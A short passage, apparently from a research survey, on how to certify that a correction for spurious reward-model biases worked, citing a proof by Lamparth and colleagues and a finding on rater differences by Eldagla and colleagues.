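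Lamparth and colleagues recommend certifying a correction by measuring the true reward and the other suspected biases in the trained language model's answers, with at least two different starting models. They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes, provided developers can measure the true reward and have a complete list of spurious features. None of the 30 publications they surveyed reported all the necessary evidence. Twelve showed that the true reward had improved after training but did not track the other biases.

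These studies test the finished model, not the variety of its training contexts. Eldagla and colleagues' earlier result comes closer to measuring that variety directly. They found that personal differences between raters hardly affected accuracy.
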